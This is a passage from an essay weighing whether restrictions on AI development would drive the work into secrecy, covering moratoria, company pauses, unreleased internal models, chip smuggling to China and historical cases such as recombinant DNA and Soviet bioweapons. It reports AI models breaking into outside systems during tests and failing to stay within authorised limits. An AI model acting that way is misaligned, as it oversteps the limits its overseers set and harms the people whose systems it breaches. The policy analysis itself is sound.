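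It is hard to say how much computing power this stopped, because a vote against data centres stops nothing in a town where nobody planned to build one. If each of the 33 places would otherwise have gained a 300-megawatt data centre, the total would be about 10 gigawatts, a third of the 29.6 gigawatts that AI data centres already have. This is a rough upper limit, because the 300 megawatts is a guess and a high average, given that a project that size would be very large for most towns. The true figure is probably much smaller, and some of the projects will move to the next county, though spending a year or two looking for another site still slows a company down.

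Unlike a local ban, a national moratorium would leave developers no other county to build in. The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would stop companies from building new AI data centres or expanding existing ones until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. By late April, no other senator had cosponsored it, according to Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026).

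Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI want superintelligence banned, but in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* they argue that a moratorium on building data centres targets the wrong thing. They point out that companies want better AI, and buildings are only one way to get it. If companies couldn't build in the United States, they could build abroad, or spend the money on better algorithms and run those in the data centres they already have. As evidence, they cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher. Training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost about $43,000 originally, and training an equivalent model now costs about $73.

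The cost has fallen by a factor of nearly 600 in the roughly seven years since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, or about 2.5 a year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If both trends are typical, developers have been gaining a factor of about 8 a year from the two together. A complete freeze on computing power would leave them with only the yearly factor of 2.5 from falling costs, and an advance that now takes one year would take about 2.3 years.

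This calculation is rough. The slowdown could be larger, because part of the fall in GPT-2's cost comes from cheaper and faster chips, which a freeze on expansion might also keep out, and because researchers need spare computing power to test new methods. It could also be smaller for a while, because companies could move chips from serving customers to training. Either way, Leahy and Alfour are right that a moratorium would not stop the research, but it would still slow it considerably, and they give that too little weight. The extra time would be of some use if safety researchers kept up their pace.

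A moratorium would also redirect work towards algorithms, which are harder to see from outside than construction sites. This would make AI development more difficult to monitor, even if every company obeyed the law.

Leahy and Alfour also argue that a unilateral moratorium would weaken the United States while China carried on. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece in the Washington Free Beacon, makes the same complaint from the other side of politics and calls the policy unilateral disarmament. ControlAI wants a treaty with inspections instead, but the Free Beacon thinks such treaties don't work.

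### Companies and their staff

The clearest slowdowns of 2026 were voluntary. In July, employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, as the Free Beacon quotes it. The signers asked for the means to slow down later but did not promise to stop working.

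Their employers then stopped some of the work. In August, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions, for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September it paused training again and shelved the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused some riskier training for several weeks.

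The timing suggests that public pressure was not the main cause of these pauses. Concern about AI in Pew's surveys has barely changed since 2023, while the pauses all came within a few months. During those months, the companies' own models began breaking into other people's computers. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed at the end of that month that its models had breached three organisations during tests. A company that has just lost control of a model in training has good reason to stop training it, whatever the public thinks.

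But the incidents also created political pressure. The sponsors of the July shutdown bill cited the Hugging Face attack, and so did Sanders when he announced his ban. In August he told OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to "pause AI development" and threatened that the Senate would act if they did not, according to the Free Beacon. A company under that threat might pause partly to show that it doesn't need a law to make it careful. The incidents seem to have been necessary for the pauses, and public unease probably made them harder to ignore, though nobody outside the companies can confidently measure how much.

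The heads of the leading AI companies had for some time been willing to discuss slowing down under certain conditions. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, collects some of their statements from early 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured trying to slow down if other countries did the same. By September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported some kind of slowdown, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*.

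Smaller companies suspect their motives. David Bellamy, a scientist at an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that his institute's model was about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He said that whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market during a freeze. Nick Frosst, a cofounder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that a slowdown arranged privately among companies would "lock in the advantage" of the few that already had the most computing power and money. Frosst and Bellamy have commercial interests too, but a leading company does give up less by pausing than its rivals do, if they all pause together.

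Voluntary pauses can achieve only so much, because a company six months behind has a strong incentive to carry on while the leaders wait. If the leaders try to prevent that with a joint agreement, they may break competition law. Four customers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they made an illegal deal to slow AI development. Whatever the merits of that lawsuit, the threat of similar ones gives companies a reason to pause alone and briefly, or to ask for a law that would bind everyone.

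OpenAI's August pause lasted weeks, and the work resumed inside the same company. The pauses delayed research without driving it elsewhere. The shelved model is a more awkward case, because a company can keep a model and use it internally after deciding not to release it. Withholding the model makes the public safer, but this benefit is partly offset because the public knows less about what the model can do.

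### Researchers who censor themselves

Controversy can change what researchers study even when no authority stops them. The best evidence comes from health research. In 2003 members of Congress and a conservative campaign group attacked a long list of US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants as a waste of taxpayers' money. Many of the grants were for research on sexual behaviour and drug use. The NIH defended every grant and withdrew no funding. The sociologist Joanna Kempner later studied what the researchers did next, interviewing 30 of them and collecting 82 survey responses for *The Chilling Effect* (2008).

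About half of Kempner's sample said they now left potentially controversial words out of their grant applications. About a quarter had dropped whole topics from their research, and four had moved to more secure jobs. About one in ten said the controversy had strengthened their commitment to the work.

Kempner's study is small and has no comparison group of similar researchers whose grants nobody attacked. Some researchers who dropped a topic might have dropped it anyway, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Still, it is hard to see why half the respondents would have started avoiding particular words without the attacks.

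The most common response was to keep studying much the same things but describe them so that a hostile reader searching a list of grants would be less likely to notice. Roughly twice as many researchers reported doing this as reported giving up a topic. Kempner's findings give the 2016 panel's warning some of the support it lacked, because political hostility made research harder for the public to see even without a ban or lost funding. They do not show that the research became less safe. The researchers still had the same funder and ethics committees, and they hid mostly vocabulary.

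It isn't clear how far this applies to AI. Kempner's researchers depended on public grants, which outsiders can look up and politicians can threaten. Most leading AI work happens in companies, where researchers need their managers' approval more than politicians'. University researchers who rely on government money are more like those Kempner studied, and they might well avoid a word like "superintelligence" if using it began to lose them grants. But the evidence for AI researchers consists mostly of individual cases, and many of those suggest that controversy has not frightened them into silence. For example, OpenAI and DeepMind employees publicly backed the Sanders-Casar bill, which could end their own projects.

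AI researchers might also withhold results because they fear what others would do with them. Physicists did this before and during the Second World War, as Mark and Scher recount. Leo Szilard and others worried that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb, and from 1940 they kept several important papers out of the journals. One of the papers reported that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Withholding the papers may have slowed the German programme, but the physicists' own work went on, and the American government soon took it over as a secret weapons project.

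## Where restricted AI work could continue

The physicists who kept their graphite results out of the journals ended up in a secret government programme. People who want to continue AI work under a restriction can also do it for a government, or they can keep it inside their company, move it to another country, or work in a small group with whatever they can download or buy. These options differ greatly in how much computing power is available and who can see the work.

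### Inside companies

Restricted AI work could continue most easily at the companies already doing it. A law that covered only the release of models would leave a company free to train them and let its own staff use them, with the same chips, engineers and money. Companies already do plenty of undisclosed work of this kind.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by a model it had not released. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI published estimates of the computing power used and summaries of some of the model's reasoning, but not the model's name or the prompts. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI is working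 on a release but has given no date. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) notes that several of the papers have since needed retraction or amendment. The count therefore overstates what the model achieved.

Companies have held back their best models before. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and the company did not plan to release it or a similar model for months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote at the time, in a post that Willison quotes, that people at a frontier laboratory usually know "where frontier capabilities are months before anyone else". In May 2026 another unreleased OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry while the company was evaluating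 it, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

By late November, some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought that some next-generation models might never be released to the public. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarizes Axios's interviews with more than two dozen people who knew of the internal discussions. They said the unreleased models were better than anything on the market at mathematics, science and AI research, but harder to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or to stop training more advanced ones. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) adds that some employees feared managers would put commercial interests first. Neither company has announced a general halt to releases, and OpenAI released two new models a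 week before the Axios report.

The people who oversee this work are mostly employees of the company doing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage, at which the company tests a model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company doesn't guarantee safety. A government knows where the companies are, so it could still inspect undisclosed work if it had the legal power to do so.

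Companies also say little about the models they do release. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each developer on 100 questions about its flagship model, such as how much computing power went into training it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave IBM 95 out of 100 and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36. The index covers flagship models, so a company could score well and still have a better model unknown outside the company.

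The average transparency score fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, but this overstates how much companies changed. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers made several questions harder and added four companies, none of which scored above 32. Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49. Part of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

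### Whether public pressure explains the secrecy

Public hostility does not seem to explain how much AI companies disclose. Concern in Pew's surveys barely moved between 2023 and 2025, while the average transparency score rose by 21 points and then fell by about 17. IBM and xAI score 81 points apart even though they face the same American public. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, rather than pressures on the industry as a whole.

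The three highest-scoring companies sell mainly to businesses, while companies that sell to consumers disclose less. Public pressure could explain this pattern, since consumer companies have more to fear from bad publicity. But business customers probably ask more questions before they buy, which would produce the same pattern.

Competition is a better explanation. Companies disclose least about their training data and computing power, which would especially interest rivals. Training data also attracts lawsuits, and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion.

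OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes GPT-6 Astra as able, with the right tools, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI has an obvious security reason not to give everyone that ability. A model that thinks for hours about each question is also expensive to offer to millions of people, so cost may be another reason, though this is a guess about motive.

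OpenAI used the mathematics release to advertise what its unreleased model could do, so it doesn't seem to be hiding from the public. Information Age suggests that the publicity could help the company's planned stock market launch.

Public pressure may still have an indirect effect. OpenAI adopted stricter safety requirements after its models broke into other people's systems and politicians reacted, and it says these requirements may delay releases. If releasing a model becomes politically damaging while training it stays legal, companies will have more reason to keep their best models for themselves.

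### Abroad

A laboratory that moves abroad needs engineers, electricity and chips. Engineers who can build serious models already work in several countries. Four of the thirteen companies in the transparency index are based outside the United States: Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, Mistral in France and AI21 in Israel. Not all of them have trained models at the largest scale. In 2024, AI21 disclosed training compute of 6 × 10²³ operations, about a seventeenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill. An institute backed by the United Arab Emirates is closer to the frontier, if its own scientist is right that it trails OpenAI and Anthropic by only six months.

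Electricity supply would not rule out many countries. If each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 100,000 of them need 140 megawatts, which is well within the output of one large power station. Hosting the whole American industry would be far harder for a country than hosting one laboratory.

The supply of chips is the main limit on where restricted AI work could continue. Cloud providers headquartered in the United States hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold since 2022, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. Some of their data centres are in other countries, but American law still applies to the owners. China makes few advanced chips of its own. The Hudson Institute, which argues for export controls, cites estimates that Huawei will produce 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents in 2026 (the B300 is a newer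 Nvidia chip than the H100). The American figure is about 6.9 million.

American exports could make up some of China's chip shortage. The Institute for Progress estimates that a new American rule could let up to a million chips go to China legally, most of them Nvidia H200s. Those chips would have about four times the computing power of the chips China could make in a year.

Some AI work already crosses borders to avoid a restriction, without any laboratory moving. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, but those companies can generally rent the same chips in data centres outside China. They could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents, according to the same estimate that puts American providers' share at 80%. The range is wide because the providers don't publish the figure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for a rule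 requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, so that the American government could see who is using the chips.

Renting of this kind moves the computing abroad while the developers stay at home under their own government's oversight, so it is weak evidence that an American laboratory would move abroad to escape a safety law. A laboratory that did move would answer to its new host government, but it would probably still need American chips or cloud providers, and the US government could deny it both.

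### Smuggling chips into China

The best-measured case of people evading an AI restriction is the smuggling of chips into China. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. The Justice Department's rationale is that transferring so much computing power to China poses an unacceptable risk to national security, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Public unease did not produce these controls, which came nearly two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when far fewer Americans were worried about AI. The case is therefore evidence about how well evasion works, but not about whether public fear leads to it.

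Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. It is also roughly what xAI had at the time.

Epoch AI's researchers reached this figure in two ways. For the first estimate, they added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. They then adjusted the total for possibly false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave a median of about 700,000.

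The first method depends heavily on what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumed a share between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every allegation were true, a detection rate of 25% would imply 1.2 million smuggled H100 equivalents, and a rate of 80% would imply 375,000. Epoch AI discounts many of the allegations, so its median estimate is well below 1.2 million.

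Earlier estimates were lower, though the ranges overlap. The table compares the estimates in H100 equivalents, using Epoch AI's conversions, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Total | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

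The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. Estimates from ChinaTalk and Epoch AI agree with this partly because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS approach to counting sellers.

Two cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged chips in Epoch AI's list. One involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that, according to press investigations, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. The missing chips may not have gone to China.

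The other involves the American server maker Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its cofounder Wally Liaw and two other men with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. They also say a broker, Ting-Wei Sun, helped fill a warehouse with thousands of non-working servers for a government inspection, and that surveillance cameras recorded a hair dryer being used to move the serial number stickers onto them.

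Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, The Indian Express reports in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw denied the charges and was due to stand trial on 2 November, and the third man is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

Smaller cases also involve false paperwork. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texan, pleaded guilty in a $160 million case that prosecutors called the first conviction for diverting AI chips, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Prosecutors said the shipping documents could describe the chips as "adapter modules". On 1 October 2026 they announced the arrest of a Californian, Greg Lui, whom they accuse of sending more than $300 million worth of chips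 through Malaysia and Singapore. Lui could face 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Actual sentences can be much shorter, such as the year and a day that Clough (2026) reports in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*.

Tighter rules seem to have increased demand for smuggled chips. In April 2025 the United States extended its licensing rule to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. The Financial Times counted more than $1 billion worth of AI chips smuggled between then and July. Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips appears to have dropped when the United States lifted the restriction.

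Smugglers got many chips past the controls, but the controls may still have held China back. China had about 9% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

A ban on training would be harder to evade than the export controls. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so a smuggler only has to get them past American officials, and the buyer can then use them openly. Anyone training a banned model in the United States would have to hide a working data centre for weeks or months. Smuggled chips also tend to arrive in small lots. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. At that scale, 300 H100s would take more than two and a half years to perform 10²⁵ operations.

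### State programmes

A government that restricts AI for everyone else may keep developing it. It has money and secrecy laws, and the US government could hire the companies that already have the chips and staff. Legislators and inspectors with security clearance might oversee a secret programme, but the public and outside researchers could not.

A public ban on AI research might well exempt military and national security work. American officials justify controls on chip exports to China by the strategic importance of computing power, and officials who believe this are unlikely to give up their own chips. The European Union's AI Act already excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An exemption could also make a ban easier to pass, because its supporters would not have to fight the defence ministry.

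Some of the public evidence about state AI work in China comes from lists of buyers. The Russian outlet CNews names several bodies that reportedly had restricted Nvidia chips by 2024, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences and state centres for aviation and space research. Prosecutors in the Lui case say his buyers included the Chinese government. Neither CNews nor the prosecutors explain what the buyers did with the chips, and a national academy of sciences has many ordinary uses for them. In the Hsu case, the US attorney said such chips could help design weapons and operate drones, but prosecutors did not say what anyone had done with them.

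An absence of public evidence would not mean much, because a government that had trained a large classified model would try to keep it out of public documents.

### Small groups and individuals

Small groups include university researchers, hobbyists, and the terrorists Kurzweil had in mind. They have the least computing power and often the least oversight. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no authority can recall the copies. People can fine-tune the model, perhaps to remove its safeguards, or use smaller models to test ideas for better training methods.

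In 2025 OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. It fine-tuned the model for biological, chemical and cyber capability, using the company's advanced training tools. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model still did not reach the level the company calls High. This is fairly reassuring about that model, since few small groups have tools as good. But OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release, and open models have improved since. The chairs of Stanford's AI Index described them in 2026 as "more competitive than ever", Help Net Security reports.

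Small groups cannot train a frontier model. One of the smallest cases in Epoch AI's list is a merchant in Shenzhen with 60 A100s, older Nvidia chips that together match about 19 H100s. Running together, the 60 chips would need about 42 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. A group with enough money could rent more chips, but a cloud company would notice an order for thousands of them and could close the account. Developers have the same power over people who use a model through the developer's servers, which was the most common form of release in 2025.

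This limit could weaken over time. OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing for an average result. A small group with a similar model might be able to find better training methods without employing many researchers. If the cost of training a given model keeps falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, as it did for GPT-2, the merchant's 42 years would shrink to about one year within four years. That reduction would take longer on the same old chips. Without a ban, the frontier would have moved far ahead by then, but a ban that held it still would give small groups a chance to catch up.

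## Four earlier cases of research under restriction

Chip smugglers did not have to do research in secret. Biology and climate science offer better evidence about research itself, because scientists in those fields have worked under restrictions for decades. The four cases are gene splicing in the 1970s, the Soviet biological weapons programme, the gene-edited babies of 2018, and attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The same questions apply to each: what the restriction covered and why, who carried on, how outsiders found out, and what happened to safety.

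### Recombinant DNA, 1971–1980

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, was one of the first people to plan such an experiment. She wanted to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts how she described the plan on a summer course and alarmed the instructor, Robert Pollack, who feared that the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Pollack called Berg to object, and Mertz decided not to go on, although no rule required her to stop.

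In July 1974 a committee that Berg chaired asked scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria drug resistance they did not already have. The other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on how the research could resume safely. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of it, immediately adopted the conference's draft as interim rules and issued full guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines specified which plasmids scientists could use for each kind of experiment and how secure the laboratory had to be, with P-4 as the highest level. They bound only researchers with NIH money, but privately funded researchers generally followed them too.

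Most scientists complied. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a US bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan found no known violations of the voluntary pause and two known violations of the guidelines. Even Charles Thomas of Harvard, who called the dangers "imaginary", kept to the rules, according to investigations into a complaint about his paperwork. But scientists had proposed this restriction themselves, and at first many believed the hazard was real. A government that restricted AI research against the wishes of most researchers could not count on the same goodwill.

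The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, went further than the NIH. In the summer of 1976 it halted the riskier experiments until it was satisfied that they were safe. A citizens' committee studied the matter, and the council lifted the halt early in 1977. The halt delayed some research, but nobody has shown that a Cambridge laboratory continued the experiments in secret.

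The temptation to cheat was greatest in the race to clone the gene for insulin, which diabetics then got from animals. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), postdoctoral researcher Axel Ullrich began cloning the rat version in January 1977. He used a new plasmid, pBR322, after hearing by telephone that an NIH committee had approved it. Ullrich apparently didn't know that the NIH's director also had to certify it. The team learned this on 4 February but kept working with its existing bacteria until at least 3 March.

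William Rutter and Howard Goodman, who ran the research, never formally reported the breach. Rutter telephoned a deputy director of the NIH, and later testified that he meant the call "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". Ullrich said he destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. In May, Rutter and Goodman announced that they had cloned the gene. Their paper named a different plasmid, pMB9, which the NIH had certified only three weeks before the paper's submission.

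The secret lasted nearly eight months. A technician's gossip reached the head of UCSF's safety committee in May, and the journal *Science* published the story on 30 September. According to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977), scientists were by then asking how the team had worked so fast under the rules when a Harvard group was taking much longer.

UCSF and the NIH investigated and took no further action. Much more came out in the 1990s, when the university sued the drug company Eli Lilly over its insulin patents and Lilly's lawyers obtained the laboratory notebooks. In 1995 a judge found that the team had knowingly broken the guidelines and had published data from the pBR322 work as if they came from pMB9. Three of the four DNA fragments in the paper began and ended at the same points as fragments Ullrich had cloned with pBR322. Walter Gilbert of Harvard, who made this comparison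 for Lilly, had been UCSF's rival in the race, but Ullrich himself agreed that the remaining fragment was very unlikely to have been reproduced by chance. The judge also quoted the words "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet" from Goodman's note of a call to Genentech, a new biotechnology company.

On appeal, the Federal Circuit reversed part of this judgment in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997). It held that naming the wrong plasmid did not affect whether the invention deserved a patent. It wrote that pBR322 "appears to have been used", and did not clear the scientists of the breach.

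pBR322 was the safer plasmid. Test results in May 1977 supported it, and the NIH certified it in July. The breach endangered nobody, and the rules had pushed Ullrich towards a slightly worse choice. The concealment mattered more for politics. Congress was considering laws on gene splicing that spring, and Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the breach might have led to stricter ones, which he believes would have been a serious mistake. Still, some scientists were hiding a breach of the rules while legislators debated how far to trust them.

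Gilbert's team needed more secure laboratories as it moved from rat genes to human ones, and it had already borrowed MIT's P-3 laboratory for about a year while Harvard finished building its own, as The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978) reports. The team went to Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment, for its work on the human insulin gene. The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978) said the experiment was possible only in Britain because of "less stringent regulations". Gilbert gives another reason in the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, saying he went for access to a P-4 laboratory, where researchers changed all their clothes, showered on the way in and out and had gas masks in case of an alarm.

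Gilbert seems to have been looking for a laboratory that met the standard, and he went there openly. Yi also says that the experiment required a P-4 laboratory, and the precautions Gilbert describes were not lax. However, Gilbert has a reputation to protect, and British rules may well have been looser on paper. A month's work failed because stray DNA had contaminated the team's equipment.

Genentech avoided the guidelines legally. The NIH worried about unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA getting into living bacteria. Herbert Boyer, a UCSF scientist who had cofounded the company, had seen breaches derail experiments and did not want to work in a P-4 laboratory, so he hired chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles to build an insulin gene from scratch, with nothing unknown in it. One of them, Arthur Riggs, recalled that the recombinant DNA controversy "actually influenced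 a change in the plan". According to *How to produce ‘marketable and profitable results for the company’*, Genentech announced on 6 September 1978 that it had cloned the human insulin gene, beating both universities.

The 2016 panel's warning does not allow for this outcome. The restriction redirected the work towards a method that avoided the hazard and was also good enough to win. It helped that the NIH's rules targeted a particular danger, because a ban on making insulin in bacteria would have left Genentech no legal route.

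Cook-Deegan counts only one deliberate breach, and it involved patients. In July 1980 Martin Cline, head of haematology at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), tried to treat two people with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, by inserting a gene into their bone marrow cells. UCLA's ethics committee had been considering his proposal for over a year. Without waiting for its answer, he treated one patient in Israel and the other in Italy, and the committee turned him down the day after he finished. He used recombinant DNA after telling both patients and the Israeli hospital that he would not. Rumours spread among blood researchers, Cline denied them to an NIH ethicist, and the *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October.

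Cline's efforts to avoid review had made his plan worse. To escape the recombinant DNA rules at UCLA, he had proposed cutting the DNA into fragments, which was arguably more dangerous and less likely to help. He had also resisted showing the plan to outside experts, in case competitors stole his ideas. Nobody had tested the treatment in animals in the form he gave it. Both patients lived for more than a decade, thanks to other treatments. Cline lost his chairmanship and several grants. His case is close to what Kurzweil feared, an ambitious person escaping oversight and doing worse work as a result. But it is only one case, and most laboratories in the field obeyed the rules.

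### Soviet biological weapons

Yi notes that at the opening of the Asilomar conference, David Baltimore of MIT ruled out discussion of the genetic engineering of human beings and the military uses of gene splicing. The Soviet government was already working on military uses.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The United States had already renounced its own weapons, a decision Joy later took as his model of relinquishment. The Soviet Union, whose programme dated from the 1920s, also signed but expanded the programme at about the same time. Public fear played no part in the expansion, but the treaty gave the government a reason to hide the programme better.

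The convention provided for no routine inspections, so the cover did not have to be very convincing. In 1973 the government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines, and did make some. Its institutes also worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons, and tried to create bacteria that antibiotics could not kill, one of the experiments Berg's committee had asked the world's scientists to postpone. Joy's remark that verification gets harder the more a forbidden activity resembles a legitimate one applies to Biopreparat, since a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon.

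Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director until 1992, moved to the United States and wrote a memoir, *Biohazard*. He said Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people and the whole programme about 60,000. Alibek built a second career on what he knew, so his more dramatic details deserve some caution, but historians accept that the programme employed tens of thousands.

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, and at least 66 people died. Officials blamed infected meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. Reports reached the West within a year. The American government suspected a leak from a weapons laboratory but could not prove it. Soviet doctors presented the meat story in the United States in 1988, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, a leading opponent of biological weapons, still found it plausible.

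In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. He had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk at the time. That summer Meselson took a team to the city. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from the autopsies, which showed that the victims had breathed in the spores. Meselson's team interviewed families to find out where each victim had been during the day on 2 April, and marked the places on a map. Most lay in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory. Sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away, and weather records showed that the wind had been blowing that way. The team published its findings in *Science* in 1994, fifteen years after the leak.

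Defectors exposed the wider programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, fled to Britain in 1989 and described it to British intelligence. British and American experts visited several sites in 1991, but their hosts denied everything. Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992. Foreign inspectors have never seen inside the main military laboratories, so nobody outside Russia can be sure that all of it stopped.

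The cover-up is better evidence than the accident itself that secrecy made the work more dangerous, because a legal laboratory can leak too. Antibiotics work best against inhaled anthrax when people take them before they feel ill, but officials could hardly tell everyone downwind to take them without admitting where the spores had come from. Other laboratories also had to wait more than a decade to learn anything from the accident.

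A large state programme can evidently stay hidden for many years, at least in a police state that controls its borders and its press. The case illustrates the risk of a treaty without inspections, which ControlAI's proposed treaty on superintelligence is meant to avoid. The case offers little evidence about what happens when a democracy restricts research because its voters are worried.

### He Jiankui and the gene-edited babies

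Human genetic engineering, the other subject Baltimore set aside, came up again in research on embryos. For most of the period from 1974 to 1997, the American government refused to fund research on in vitro fertilisation but did not forbid it, and the research moved to private clinics. According to Cook-Deegan, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the government had given up its most direct means of preventing bad practice when it refused to fund the research. This supports the idea that restriction can move research out of its overseers' reach, although the clinics operated openly.

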